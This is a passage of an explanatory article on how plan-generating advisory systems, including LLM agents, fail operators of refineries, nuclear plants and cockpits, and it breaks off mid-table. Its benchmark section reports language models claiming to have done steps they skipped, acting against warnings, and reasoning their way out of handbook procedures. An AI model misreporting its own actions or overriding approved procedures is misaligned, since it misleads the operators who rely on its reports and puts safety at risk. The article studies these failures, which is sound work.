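# How Plan-Generating Decision Support Fails Operators in Safety-Critical Control

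## What plan-generating advisory systems do and the three ways they fail

A plan-generating advisory system is software that proposes a course of action to the person controlling a hazardous process (the operator), who then carries it out or refuses it. Engineers have built or proposed such systems for oil refineries, chemical plants and nuclear control rooms. A plan is an ordered set of steps for the situation at hand. The software draws these steps from a procedure library, which contains the approved written procedures for normal, abnormal and emergency conditions in a form a computer can use.

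The idea is several decades old. Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-risk Industrial Systems*, argued that dangerous processes require careful thought about which decisions to leave to the designer, the operator or elsewhere. By the 1990s the nuclear industry was using expert systems, programs that reason from the stored knowledge of human specialists, to advise operators. The newest designs use a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, as the planner, but the operator's job has changed much less.

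### The operator's task

Automatic controls keep a modern plant steady most of the time. *Projection and Reaction for Decision Support in Refineries* (Krebsbach and Musliner, 2005) describes the fluidized catalytic cracking unit, the part of a refinery that turns crude oil into gasoline and other products. A typical unit has about a thousand sensors and a few hundred valves and other devices that the control system can move. Simple feedback loops make most of these movements, each keeping one measurement near a set value. The operator monitors the unit, adjusts the set values and runs routine jobs such as shutting down a compressor for maintenance.

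In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) called leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions the "classic" approach, and she warned that automation may expand the problems with the human operator instead of eliminating them. *Use of computers to enhance nuclear power plant diagnosis and operator response* (1998), a workshop report from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes the same problem. A plant runs well with little for the operator to do, then goes out of control, and "a stressed and ill informed operator" has to make important decisions amid alarm and panic.

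Alarms are supposed to help at that moment. No person can watch every sensor, so the alarm system monitors them and alerts the operator when a measurement crosses a limit. According to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), every alarm should have a defined response, and the operator should have time to carry it out before the condition escalates. In a serious upset, alarms no longer meet that standard. Krebsbach and Musliner report that a minor refinery incident often sets off dozens of alarms, and a major one can set off hundreds within a few seconds. Engineers call this an alarm flood, which a glossary from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines as alarms arriving faster than the operator can effectively manage. The glossary's example is more than ten alarms in ten minutes, a rate that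 a major refinery incident can far exceed.

The standard case is the refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, where operators had too much information, some of it false, before an explosion and fire on 24 July 1994. Staff had faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the accident. The regulator's case summary, HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists the excess of alarms among the causes of a weakened response, along with control-room graphics that gave no overview of the process and a valve that was shut while the control system showed it open. *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for a particle accelerator, still cautions designers that a bad alarm system can create more problems than it solves.

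In principle, the operator also has a written procedure for each common or dangerous situation. Refinery procedures can run to dozens of pages, with many branches, because the exact state of the plant is almost never certain. Some cover a broad condition, such as a loss of air pressure from an unknown source, and others cover a single broken part, such as the driveshaft of one lubricating-oil pump. Many of the steps only gather information, such as taking a sample or confirming a reading. Others are direct commands. For example, one simplified response to a loss of combustion air in the cracking unit has five steps: lower the temperature of the riser (the vessel where the reaction takes place) to 930 degrees Fahrenheit, stop the residual feed, stop the slurry feed, cut the main feed to 20,000 barrels a day, and add oxygen. A novice can follow these steps, but experienced operators generally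 leave some residual feed running, which is still safe and loses less production.

Operators also depart from written procedures in less expert ways. *Plant + Control System + Human* (Krebsbach and Musliner, 2003) draws on visits to more than five refineries and more than a week of formal observation. When a procedure told operators to close a valve gradually over half an hour, one might close it in two large movements a few minutes apart, then spend hours steadying the plant without recognizing the cause. At several plants, the binders of procedures had sat untouched for years. This evidence is old, and the researchers themselves describe it as anecdotal, but it suggests why someone would want software that finds the right procedure and displays it while there is time to use it.

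### What the software adds

An alarm display shows that a measurement has crossed a limit. A diagnosis tool names a probable cause, and an automatic controller changes something in the plant by itself. An advisory system fills a recognized gap between diagnosis and control by listing steps for a person to take. According to a review by MITRE, an American research organization, Curry and Gai divided the response to a failure into detecting, identifying and correcting it in a 1976 scheme. They observed that people can go wrong at each stage when their mental model of the system does not match reality.

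Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) explain in *OperAItor* that the right intervention depends on the current state of the process, which equipment still works, what the procedures permit and what the action will do next, as well as on the diagnosis. A planner can identify the fault correctly and still recommend a step that brings on an automatic shutdown sooner. They built a simulated chemical plant with ordinary control loops and independent safety functions, and ran it through 20 fault scenarios. With no agent choosing recovery actions, 18 scenarios ended in a plant stop. When language-model agents chose the actions and a further check screened them, the number fell to between five and eight for three of the four models tested. The agents acted on the simulation directly, with no human operator, so the result shows how much the choice of action matters but does not show whether an operator would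 take the advice.

Automatic control can respond wrongly when a condition it depends on changes. In the cracking unit, one loop holds the riser temperature steady by opening a valve to admit more hot catalyst whenever the temperature drops. That works as long as the air supply is constant. In one incident that Krebsbach and Musliner studied, a blower malfunction cut the combustion air by half. The temperature fell, as it would for lack of catalyst, and the loop's response was to add more, which would have cooled the riser further. Under the official procedure, the operator had to enter an abnormally low target temperature so that the loop would not open the valve. An operator in that position has to understand the plant and also predict how the controller will affect it.

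Krebsbach and Musliner helped develop an advisory system for this setting, the Abnormal Event Guidance and Information System (AEGIS). It chose goals, planned how to reach them from a library of procedures, and either executed the steps or suggested them to the operator. Strictly advisory software proposes actions and never takes them, so AEGIS was advisory only when it suggested steps. Current work also distinguishes proposing actions from executing them. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), the language model proposes recovery actions and a separate validator checks each one before it reaches the plant. *NuHF Claw* (2026), a design for nuclear control rooms, argues against giving an AI agent unconstrained authority to execute actions because this erodes the operator's ultimate power to decide.

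### Three failures and a fourth error

Because the operator stays in charge, the outcome depends on whether the software produces a plan, whether the plan suits the situation, and whether the operator acts on it.

Sometimes the system delivers no plan. The library may hold nothing that fits, an automatic release check (a test that a draft must pass before the operator sees it) may block the draft, or the computation may take too long. A plan that arrives after the operator has had to commit counts as no plan. The IAEA report raised this concern in the 1990s, when expert systems slowed down as their knowledge bases grew, while events in the plant continued at their own pace. In some situations, the system also has little to recommend. In four scenarios where their simulated condenser lost its cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found that no single action they evaluated would have saved the run.

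At other times the system delivers an incorrect plan, and the operator catches the error and rejects the plan before acting. The operator has used time and attention to read the plan and find the flaw, and must then find another response, from a second proposal or from memory, while the fault is still developing.

The worst case is an incorrect plan that the operator accepts. The steps themselves then do damage, or they leave the original fault to grow while everyone believes the response is under way. One cause of this failure is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without looking for evidence against it.

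A plan is incorrect if, in the actual situation, it would fail to reach its goal or would cause avoidable harm. This definition does not depend on whether the plan follows the approved procedure. At Milford Haven, the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut. A plan that relied on that indication could have matched its procedure line by line and still been incorrect. The five-step response to lost combustion air counts as correct because it is safe and achieves its goal, even though it gives up some production that an expert would have kept.

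An operator can also reject a correct plan from the system. In this fourth possible error, the loss comes from the operator's judgment of the advice rather than from the software.

### Looking for the failures at the design stage

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) offers design teams a method for searching for these failures before anyone builds the system. The method builds on work by LaMonica and colleagues, which models the human and the machine as two parallel loops of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, often running at different speeds. Analysts look for possible failures at the points where one loop passes something to the other.

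The method has five steps. Analysts draw an activity diagram with a lane for each party, then mark every point where one party's action feeds into the other's observation. They apply a general list of failure modes to each point, narrow the list to the specific application, and trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The general list comes from sets of questions that Larwood and colleagues call lenses. One lens concerns the human: does the user intend to use the output in the way the designer meant? The possible answers are use, misuse, abuse and disuse. Another concerns the machine, and asks six things about its output:

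- how often it is acceptable
- whether the unacceptable cases follow a pattern
- whether the same input always gives the same result
- whether a small change of input produces a large change of output
- how the system handles and reports uncertainty
- whether performance falls off gently at the edge of the conditions it was built for

Their worked example is an invented air traffic control system that recommends changes to a runway schedule. In December 2023, a controller with a complex and heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency, and this incident inspired the example. In the invented scenario, an aircraft requests an unplanned landing, the software recommends a new landing sequence, and the controller either accepts it or uses their own. The analysts single out the moment when the recommendation appears on the screen. It may change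 too often to follow, be incomprehensible, or take too long to understand.

A recommendation that the controller cannot understand in time has no benefit, and in practice leaves the controller without a plan. If this keeps happening, the controller may stop reading the recommendations (disuse) and so reject correct ones, or may accept them without understanding them (misuse), including incorrect ones. The analysts find two possible causes of incomprehensible recommendations: data at the edge of the software's operating range, and a sequence that changes with every small change of input.

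The remedies Larwood and colleagues suggest include monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance and warning them when the system nears the edge of its range, though they concede that this edge can be hard to detect. Downes and Chung, in *Hazards in Advising Autonomy*, have a similar aim for unmanned aircraft and apply hazard modeling to the quality and behavior of automatic advice. Larwood and colleagues did not test their method on a working system. A design team can use it to identify points on the diagram where misuse is possible, but not to estimate how often misuse happens or how much harm it does.

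### What the failures cost on average

A short formula brings frequency and cost together. Let an event be any occasion on which the operator needs a plan. The average loss per event is

L = nN + w[dC + (1 − d)A]

Here n is the chance that the system delivers no plan, and N is the loss when that happens. w is the chance of an incorrect plan, and the catch rate d is the share of delivered incorrect plans that the operator rejects before acting on them. C is the loss from an incorrect plan that the operator catches, and A is the loss from one that the operator accepts. The loss is zero when the operator carries out a correct plan, so L measures the loss relative to a system that always delivers a correct plan to an operator who always follows it.

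Calculations of this kind have a precedent in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, a paper in NASA's technical archive. It uses expected values to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures, based on each one's rates of missed failures and false alarms, the prior probability of a failure, and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions.

The long-run example uses invented numbers to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose the system delivers no plan in 5 percent of events and an incorrect plan in 4 percent, and the operator catches three out of four incorrect plans. Suppose also that the loss is 1 unit when the operator catches an incorrect plan, 2 units when the system delivers no plan, and 50 units when the operator accepts an incorrect plan.

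| Outcome | Chance per event | Cost | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Incorrect plan, caught | 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Incorrect plan, accepted | 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Correct plan | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.63 |

Accepted incorrect plans occur in only one event out of a hundred, but they account for 0.50 of the average loss of 0.63, or nearly four-fifths. Empty screens are five times as common, so an engineer who only counted failures might well work on the wrong problem.

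Of the invented figures, A affects this conclusion the most. With the other values fixed, accepted incorrect plans cause more total loss than missing plans whenever A is above 10. A could be lower in a plant where the protective systems reliably stop a bad plan before it does much harm, and missing plans would then cause the greater loss. The value of C is also debatable. Setting it below N assumes that an operator who rejects a plan still has something to use, perhaps a second proposal. If rejection leaves the operator with nothing and less time, C should be larger than N, but even at C = 3 the loss rises only to 0.69.

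The formula can also show whether the system is worth having. Suppose an operator without the system loses 2 on every event, the same as when the system delivers nothing. The system then cuts the average loss to 0.63, even with its incorrect plans. Once A passes 187, the operator would do better without the system. The loss from accepting a single plan that destroys a unit could plausibly be that much larger than the loss from a few wasted minutes.

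The formula leaves out correct plans that the operator rejects, which would need their own term. It also uses a single fixed catch rate, which assumes that an operator is equally likely to spot every kind of mistake.

### A falling level reading

You can't tell much from an average about how a decision looks to the person making it. The cooling-loop example, a second invented case, follows a single event.

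A closed loop of pipes carries coolant around a piece of equipment that must not overheat. A sensor reports the level of coolant in the loop's tank, and the reading starts to fall. Either the loop is leaking, or the sensor has failed and the coolant level hasn't changed. If the loop is leaking, the operator must isolate it by closing valves so that no more coolant escapes. If the sensor has failed, the operator must take it out of service and keep the loop running.

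The procedure library has a sound procedure for each situation, but each procedure is harmful in the other situation. If the operator isolates a healthy loop because of a faulty sensor, the equipment loses its cooling. Disabling a healthy sensor leaves the coolant draining and removes the only reading that showed the loss.

All three failures can arise here. The system may find that both procedures fit the falling reading equally well and deliver no plan. It may propose taking the sensor out of service, and the operator may reject the plan because a colleague has just mentioned a wet floor beside the pump. If nobody has mentioned the floor, the plan may look reasonable and the operator may accept it.

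A second level sensor would help, but the plant may not have one. Krebsbach and Musliner found that refineries often removed sensors because replacing them took up the largest part of the maintenance budget. The operator of the cooling loop may have only a single falling level reading, two approved procedures that call for opposite actions, and an on-screen recommendation for one of them.

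## How a plan is built from procedures and where errors enter

The software starts with raw sensor signals and produces the recommendation on the operator's screen in stages. It estimates the state of the plant, diagnoses a cause, finds the procedures that apply, puts their steps in order, fills in the numbers and displays the result. Some designs skip a stage or run two at once. In all of them, later stages use the output of earlier ones, so a mistake made long before the steps are chosen can make the plan wrong.

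Small error rates add up along the chain. In the long-run example, the chance of an incorrect plan was 4 percent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the six stages goes wrong in 0.7 percent of events, independently of the others, and that no later stage corrects the error. The chance of at least one error is then 1 − 0.993⁶, or about 4.1 percent, even though an engineer who tested any one stage alone would find it more than 99 percent reliable.

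### From sensor signal to screen

State estimation turns measurements into a description of the plant, such as that the tank is two-thirds full, the pump is running and the return valve is open. Errors enter at this stage when a false reading makes the description wrong. At Milford Haven, the description showed a valve as open when it was shut. A better-known case is Air France flight 447, which NASA researchers recount in Freedman and Frank's *Proceedings of the Workshop on User Interfaces and Scheduling and Planning* (2017). Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot and automatic thrust disengaged, and the crew received a series of different warnings before the aircraft stalled and fell into the ocean.

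In the cooling loop, the only measurement is a falling signal from one sensor. If the software stores this as "the level is falling", it rules out a failed sensor before diagnosis begins, whereas "the reading is falling" allows for either a real drop or a failed sensor. Designs that use a language model must also convert the numbers into sentences correctly. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an assistant for a reactor test rig that does this conversion for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. When a situation was ambiguous, the assistant asked for more information, which would also be a sensible response to the falling reading.

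Diagnosis then names a cause. A wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong procedure, and the nuclear industry tried to remove this dependence on diagnosis after the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979. According to Massaiu, it adopted symptom-based procedures, which let a crew restore the plant's safety functions without diagnosing the specific event. Crews still have to judge, for example, whether a procedure's entry conditions hold. The approach also needs a response that suits every likely cause of the symptom. The cooling loop's library has no such response because its two procedures call for opposite actions, so someone or something still has to tell a leak from a failed sensor.

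The software can now look for a procedure. To a computer, a procedure is a record with named parts, and the two records for the cooling loop might look like this:

| Part | Isolate the loop | Take the level sensor out of service |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Level reading falls below its low limit | Level reading falls below its low limit |
| Entry condition | Coolant is escaping from the loop | The sensor has failed and the level is steady |
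| Steps | Stop the pump; close the supply valve; close the return valve | Switch off the sensor's automatic functions; disconnect the sensor; keep the pump running |
| Expected response | Level reading stops falling | Flow and equipment temperature stay normal |
| If the response does not come | Close the upstream hand valve and shut the equipment down | Reconnect the sensor and treat the event as a leak |

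The trigger is the observation that makes the software consider a procedure, and the entry condition is what must be true for that procedure to be the right response. Here the two procedures have the same trigger, and no instrument reports either entry condition directly. *SOPRAG* (2026), a retrieval system for industrial procedures, addresses this with a graph that leads from observable states through possible causes to the procedure that resolves them. A second graph connects equipment and alarm codes to the procedures that govern them, and a third preserves the order of steps within each procedure.

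A record can also be out of date. If a contractor moved the supply valve last spring and nobody revised the procedure, an operator following the second step of the isolation will go to the wrong place. Pangaro, who documented a coaching system for emergency procedures at a nuclear plant, called tracking revisions a critical part of the work. If the operator asked why the system suggested fully opening a certain valve, the screen showed the chain of conditions behind the suggestion, including that the valve was closed, and the revision number of the procedures in use.

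Two current, correct procedures can still conflict. If the loop is leaking and the level sensor has also failed, both triggers fire and at least part of each entry condition holds, but one procedure stops the pump and the other keeps it running. A program that merges their steps without checking for conflicts will produce a plan with contradictory instructions for the pump.

A numbered list is not enough to order the steps, because a step's timing can depend on events as well as on other steps. The NASA researchers study the Cockpit Hierarchical Activity Planning and Execution system (CHAP-E), a display that guides airline pilots through stored procedures or plans from an automated planner. A CHAP-E plan contains events that should occur, actions the pilots must take, and monitors, which are conditions that must hold throughout an interval. In the plan for one approach to San Francisco, the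 pilots must lower the landing gear before the aircraft descends through 1,500 feet above the runway. Preferably, they do this after setting the flaps to 20 degrees and before passing a point about five nautical miles from the runway. Most actions are tied to events, such as passing that point, rather than to clock times, because the wind affects when those events occur. If the airspeed leaves its permitted range, a monitor fails and the plan becomes invalid until the pilots or the planner revise it.

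Steps can be left out or put in the wrong order here. If the isolation procedure is missing its first step, the pump pushes against closed valves. The same happens for a while if the three steps are reversed. Someone reading quickly could easily approve either version.

Some values in a plan stay blank until the information they depend on is available. CHAP-E cannot fill in the landing part of a flight until air traffic control has assigned a runway and the pilots have accepted it. The GPT-4o assistant on the reactor test rig supplied numbers itself, advising the operator to move the controls in 5 percent steps, 30 seconds apart, and to pause at 80 percent rod position. A wrong number can make an otherwise correct sequence of steps harmful.

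The display can also introduce errors, because one written line may require several actions at the console. *AutoGraph* (2025) maps each sentence of a procedure onto a path through the screens of a digital nuclear control room. It flags sentences that involve more than one action as traps for human error. Even checking whether one pressure reads 13.86 megapascals involves a path through the screens.

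### Three ways of assembling the steps

The oldest method is selection from a plan library. Each entry is a rule of the form "in condition X, plan Y achieves Z". Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, give the standard notation for a family of programs that choose actions from stored know-how:

φ[α]ψ

Plan α is a reasonable one to adopt for achieving ψ when the program believes condition φ. "Believes" here has a narrow meaning: φ holds in the program's stored description of the world. For the cooling loop, one rule would read

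(coolant is escaping) [isolate the loop] (remaining coolant stays in)

and the program would select it whenever the stored description included a leak and the current goal was to keep the coolant. A plan may also contain a smaller goal in place of a step, in which case the program searches its rules again for a way to reach it. That is how a short library can yield long plans. The weak point is φ. The rule can be perfectly sound and still fire on a false belief.

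The Operator Advisor System, which Bhatnagar, Miller and colleagues (1990) described in *Nuclear Technology*, already automated much of the chain. Its software divided the operator's work into four tasks: monitoring the plant, interpreting data, executing procedures and diagnosing causes. It checked for threats to safety, abnormal events on a prepared list, and general deviations from normal. When it found one, it identified the procedures to use, displayed their steps and monitored whether the actions succeeded.

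Diagnosis ran in parallel with the procedure, so the operator could begin to stabilize the plant while the program was still working out the cause. The program could shift focus if priorities changed, and it had a provision for cases in which no procedure existed or the available ones could not succeed. Bhatnagar and colleagues tested the system on one scenario with a limited number of procedures, and it responded as its procedures and stored knowledge specified. This shows only that the program followed its library, not whether the library was right for events outside the test.

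Automated planners build a plan by searching over single actions instead of choosing a whole plan. Each action has preconditions (what must be true before it) and effects (what changes after it). For example, "Close the supply valve" might have the precondition that the pump has stopped and the effect that no coolant enters the loop. Given a starting state and a goal, the planner tries combinations of actions until it finds a sequence in which each action's preconditions hold when it is carried out and the goal holds at the end. Within the planner's model of the plant, such a sequence cannot have missing or misordered steps.

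The model of the plant may be incomplete. If the engineer who described the pump forgot to record that stopping it also stops the cooling, a planner given the goal of keeping coolant in the tank can shut the pump down and report success while the equipment overheats. Batres et al. explain that chemical plants are hard to model for planning because the important state is that of the chemicals inside, whereas in most planning problems it is the position of the hardware. Their planner therefore needs a model of how the equipment connects, models of the physical and chemical behavior, templates for the actions, and an output format that someone can carry out.

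In *Generating Procedures and Recovery Sequences*, Heymann, Degani and Barshi use a formal system model to compute which sequences of actions could limit the consequences of a failure and bring the system to recovery. They offer the method to designers for analyzing emergency procedures, so search can also help to write the procedure library.

A language model can take over much of this work from rules or a search program. The designer gives it a description of the plant's state, some retrieved procedures and perhaps a list of permitted commands, and the model writes a plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) weakens what was until recently the obvious objection, that language models plan poorly. Corrêa and colleagues gave three families of models 360 new tasks of the kinds used in a planning competition, and verified the answers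 with a separate program. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the strongest conventional planner solved 234. Replacing all the meaningful names in the tasks with meaningless ones lowered the models' performance, though Gemini 3.1 Pro remained competitive.

Those tasks came with complete and exact descriptions, but a plant in trouble does not. The drop after the names were changed also hints that the models rely on what words usually mean. This helps when a valve behaves as valves usually do, but it could mislead them when the plant has an unusual rule for that valve.

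Retrieval is meant to supply the unusual rules. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) places operating procedures directly in the model's instructions. When the procedures did not cover a situation, the models usually generated commands from common sense, and the results were not always accurate. When no entry matches, a rule-based library leaves the screen empty, but a language model tends to return something anyway, so the operator may see an incorrect plan.

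Adding more text does not by itself prevent errors. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) warns that retrieved passages can bring in irrelevant or conflicting information and confuse the model. Vyas and Mercangöz store their simulated chemical plant as a graph of 680 items and 1,157 relations, including 16 kinds of fault and 20 symptoms. To limit the text given to the model, their software retrieves only the items one link away from the equipment, faults and protections concerned in each diagnosis. If a pump trips, for example, the model receives the name of the spare pump and the command that starts it.

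### Language-model agents that recover from a fault

*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of such a workflow. Its workflow divides the operator's duties among six software components, which the paper calls agents, although only two depend mainly on a language model.

A monitoring agent compares sensor and actuator signals with normal behavior and reports a fault. Only the next two agents use language models. The first, a planning agent, searches a graph of plant knowledge for the plant's possible operating states, the permitted transitions between them and the conditions for each transition. It then picks a low-risk path from the faulty state to an acceptable one. The second, an action agent, turns the path into commands, such as opening a valve to 30 percent. A simulation agent tries the commands on a computer model of the plant with the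 fault present. A validation agent applies fixed rules to the simulated result, checking safety interlocks, operating limits, recovery time and how fast the actuators have to move. If the plan fails a check, a reprompting agent tells the earlier agents which one, and they try again. If time or attempts run out, a fallback takes over.

Vyas and colleagues tested the workflow on two simulated plants. One is a mixing unit with four tanks, a main pump and a bypass pump, where the agents switch equipment on and off. The other is a stirred chemical reactor, where ordinary controllers keep running and the agents change the target values for temperature, level and inlet flow. They used two small, inexpensive OpenAI models, both far behind the best available in 2026, and ran each fault ten times per model.

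| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit: pump failure | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: clogging | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: sensor fault | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: leak | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: fouled cooling surface | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
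| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly shut | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The published totals for the mixing unit are 60 out of 60 for one model and 51 out of 60 for the other, but the five faults account for only 50 runs per model. The other ten runs were probably fault-free, in which case the weaker model recovered in 41 of the 50 runs with faults.

With the weakened pump, GPT-4o-mini's planning agent correctly chose a state that avoided the main pump. The action agent then switched on everything that state required and the main pump as well, apparently redoing a choice the plan had already made. In that scenario, 71 of its 184 activations were unnecessary. With the sensor fault, the planning agent sometimes chose the bypass when the normal route still worked, and the action agent carried out the mistaken plan without error. Neither model left out required equipment in any of the mixing runs.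 The graph listed what each state needed, which seems to have prevented omissions, but it did not prevent unnecessary additions.

Of the runs that needed correction, retrying with feedback fixed 44 percent with the weakened pump, 33 percent with the sensor fault and none with the stuck cooling valve. Vyas and colleagues conclude that feedback can repair a passing mistake but cannot make up for the model's failure to locate the fault, because the model may keep proposing plausible actions that do not apply.

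The experiments treated the location of the fault as given, which limits how far the results apply. The simulation agent tests each plan against the fault that the monitoring agent reported. If the report is wrong, the plan is tested against the wrong fault and may well pass. For example, if the monitoring agent wrongly reported a failed sensor in the cooling loop, a plan to disconnect the sensor would do well in a simulation with a failed sensor and a full tank. Vyas and colleagues also acknowledge that their computer model can only test faults that someone has modeled in advance.

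The whole workflow is automated, so once a plan passes validation, the software sends the commands to the simulated plant without anyone's consent. An advisory version would stop at that point and show the operator the validated steps, along with the diagnosis and the reasons for them. Vyas and colleagues claim readable reasons as one benefit of using a language model.

It would also need more time. A complete run on the mixing unit, including the simulations, took about 33 seconds with GPT-4.1-mini, and an operator would then need time to read and consider each plan. Because the plant keeps changing, the software would have to repeat its simulation if the operator hesitated, and it would have to track which steps the operator actually performed. The success rates in the table would not stay the same, because the operator would reject some good plans as well as some bad ones.

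### Emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit

The mixing unit has a few states and a graph showing what each one requires. A longer written procedure without such a graph produces a different pattern of errors. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on emergencies in two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180.

The simulated cockpit has three kinds of variable. The model can read instruments and warnings, can both read and set controls such as the fuel selector, and can neither read nor set hidden facts such as whether a fire is burning. A hidden fact changes only after the model takes the necessary actions in an order that works. The scenario assumes that a human captain flies the aircraft while the model handles the systems. If the model issues a dangerous command, the simulator carries it out and records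 the violation without notifying the model.

Yuan and colleagues wrote 73 tasks with 259 safety constraints, all from the manufacturers' handbooks. Each model attempted each task three times. An attempt succeeded only if the model reached every goal of the procedure without breaking a safety constraint. A violation counted even if the model later corrected it.

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Runs without a safety violation | Tasks with three successes in three runs |
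|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 72.6% | 97.3% | 53.4% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 59.4% | 99.5% | 42.5% |
| qwen3.7-max | 58.9% | 90.4% | 50.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 96.3% | 41.1% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 46.1% | 96.8% | 28.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.7% | 90.0% | 20.5% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 29.2% | 85.8% | 8.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 28.3% | 86.3% | 12.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22.4% | 81.3% | 11.0% |
| Nex-N2-Pro | 21.0% | 77.2% | 2.7% |
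| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 18.7% | 84.0% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12.3% | 79.9% | 2.7% |

In most of the failed runs (1,068 of 1,604), the model achieved all the critical goals of the procedure but left some other requirement undone. Another 516 runs missed a critical goal, and only 20 completed everything but broke a safety constraint. The models were also inconsistent. When a model left out a step, it had usually performed that step in another run of the same task. This was true of 88 percent of GPT-5.6-sol's omissions, though it made only 25.

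Six of the models also answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions about aviation, scoring between 74 and 89 percent. Their success rates in the cockpit were lower, from 12 to 59 percent, and a higher test score did not always mean a higher success rate.

To find out what went wrong, Yuan and colleagues read all 557 failed runs of four models that return their reasoning as text. They arrived at six labels:

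- Missing critical step: the model never performs or mentions a required step in any run of that type of emergency.
- Reasoned deviation from the handbook: the model gives a reason for doing something that the handbook contradicts. This label applied to 39.1 percent of the failed runs.
- Acting against feedback: the model reads a warning or an unmet requirement and goes ahead anyway.
- Execution drift: the model lists a step and then skips it without explanation, or claims to have done something it has not.
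- Inconsistent execution: the model omits a step that it performs in another run, or changes a correct setting to a wrong one, with no visible reason. This was the commonest label, at 54.4 percent.
- Misreading the state: the model draws a conclusion about the aircraft or the instructions that the available information contradicts.

Several of these errors combined in one run. The Cessna had a simulated electrical fire, for which the procedure begins by switching off the standby battery. The model deepseek-v4-pro left the battery connected on the grounds that it "should probably stay in ARM for normal operation". It then performed the other isolation steps and used the extinguisher, but the fire kept burning because the battery was still on. Five checks of the warning panel all showed the fire warning. The model treated this as a light that might need a reset, opened the cabin vents and restored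 the power. The correct procedure includes both actions, but only after the fire is out.

The models' reasons for departing from the handbook often made sense in general but were wrong for that aircraft. For an engine fire in the Piper, the handbook says to open the cowl flap, an adjustable vent on the engine's casing. Three of the four models closed it in 29 of their 36 runs on those tasks, to starve the fire of oxygen. In the Cessna, all four left avionics on so that the pilot could navigate and communicate, although the handbook says to switch them off.

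Errors of this sort seem harder to eliminate than forgetfulness. The number of failed items with no visible reason fell from 526 for the weakest of the four models to 114 for the strongest, while the number with a stated reason stayed between 117 and 164. Even GPT-5.6-sol, which was not among the four, succeeded in only 40 percent of runs on the types of emergency where the shared reasons clustered, against 80 percent on a comparison set.

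The largest limitation is that Yuan and colleagues gave the models neither the text of the emergency procedures nor a way to look up a checklist, and told them to rely on their own aviation knowledge. An advisory system with a procedure library should leave out fewer steps, as the results from the mixing unit suggest. It is less clear that a library would stop a model from generating reasons to skip a step. GPT-4o-mini switched on the main pump even though the graph's equipment list for the chosen state did not include it. The models in the cockpit also carried out actions directly, so the scores include no correction by a pilot.

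### Faithful to the procedure and still incorrect

*AeroCopilotBench* treats the handbook as the standard of correctness, which is reasonable for a test whose tasks come from the handbook.

A procedure works only if its entry condition holds, the equipment behaves as the procedure's writer assumed, and the situation stays the same long enough for someone to finish it. A plan can copy every step correctly even when one of these conditions is not met. Vyas and Mercangöz describe a case in which the equipment does not behave as assumed. If a column's pressure controller has already reached its limit, changing its target further may have no effect, even though the command is valid and would have worked an hour earlier.

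In the cooling loop example, the plan fails because the procedure's entry condition is not met. Suppose the loop is leaking and the software selects the procedure for a failed sensor. The record is current, the steps are complete and in order, and the operator carries them out. The procedure's check is that flow and equipment temperature stay normal. This check passes at first because the pump keeps circulating the remaining coolant while the tank empties. With the sensor disconnected, the next sign of trouble may be a rise in temperature.

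The opposite mistake can also lead to further wrong actions. If the sensor has failed and the operator isolates a healthy loop, the reading may keep falling. Under the procedure, this means that the isolation did not work, and the operator is then supposed to close another valve and shut the equipment down.

An automatic comparison with the procedure will not find either error. *A Traceable AI-Agent Operation Framework Using Graph-Based Procedures* (Park, McComb and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for simulated nuclear incidents in which a language model selects actions from a graph of steps, conditions and equipment. The software checks that each action has an allowed form and that the simulator can execute it. A full check against the procedure's current step, branch and purpose is left for future work. Such a check would catch actions selected from the wrong branch, but it would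 still approve disconnecting a working level sensor if the plant's stored description listed the sensor as failed.

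## When the system delivers no plan

An advisory system can leave the screen empty for several reasons, and the operator's best next move depends on which one applies. In the cooling-loop example, the causes might look like this:

| Cause | How it could happen in the cooling loop | What the operator could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure fits | The level reading jumps up and down, and the library covers only a falling reading | Nobody prepared for this event |
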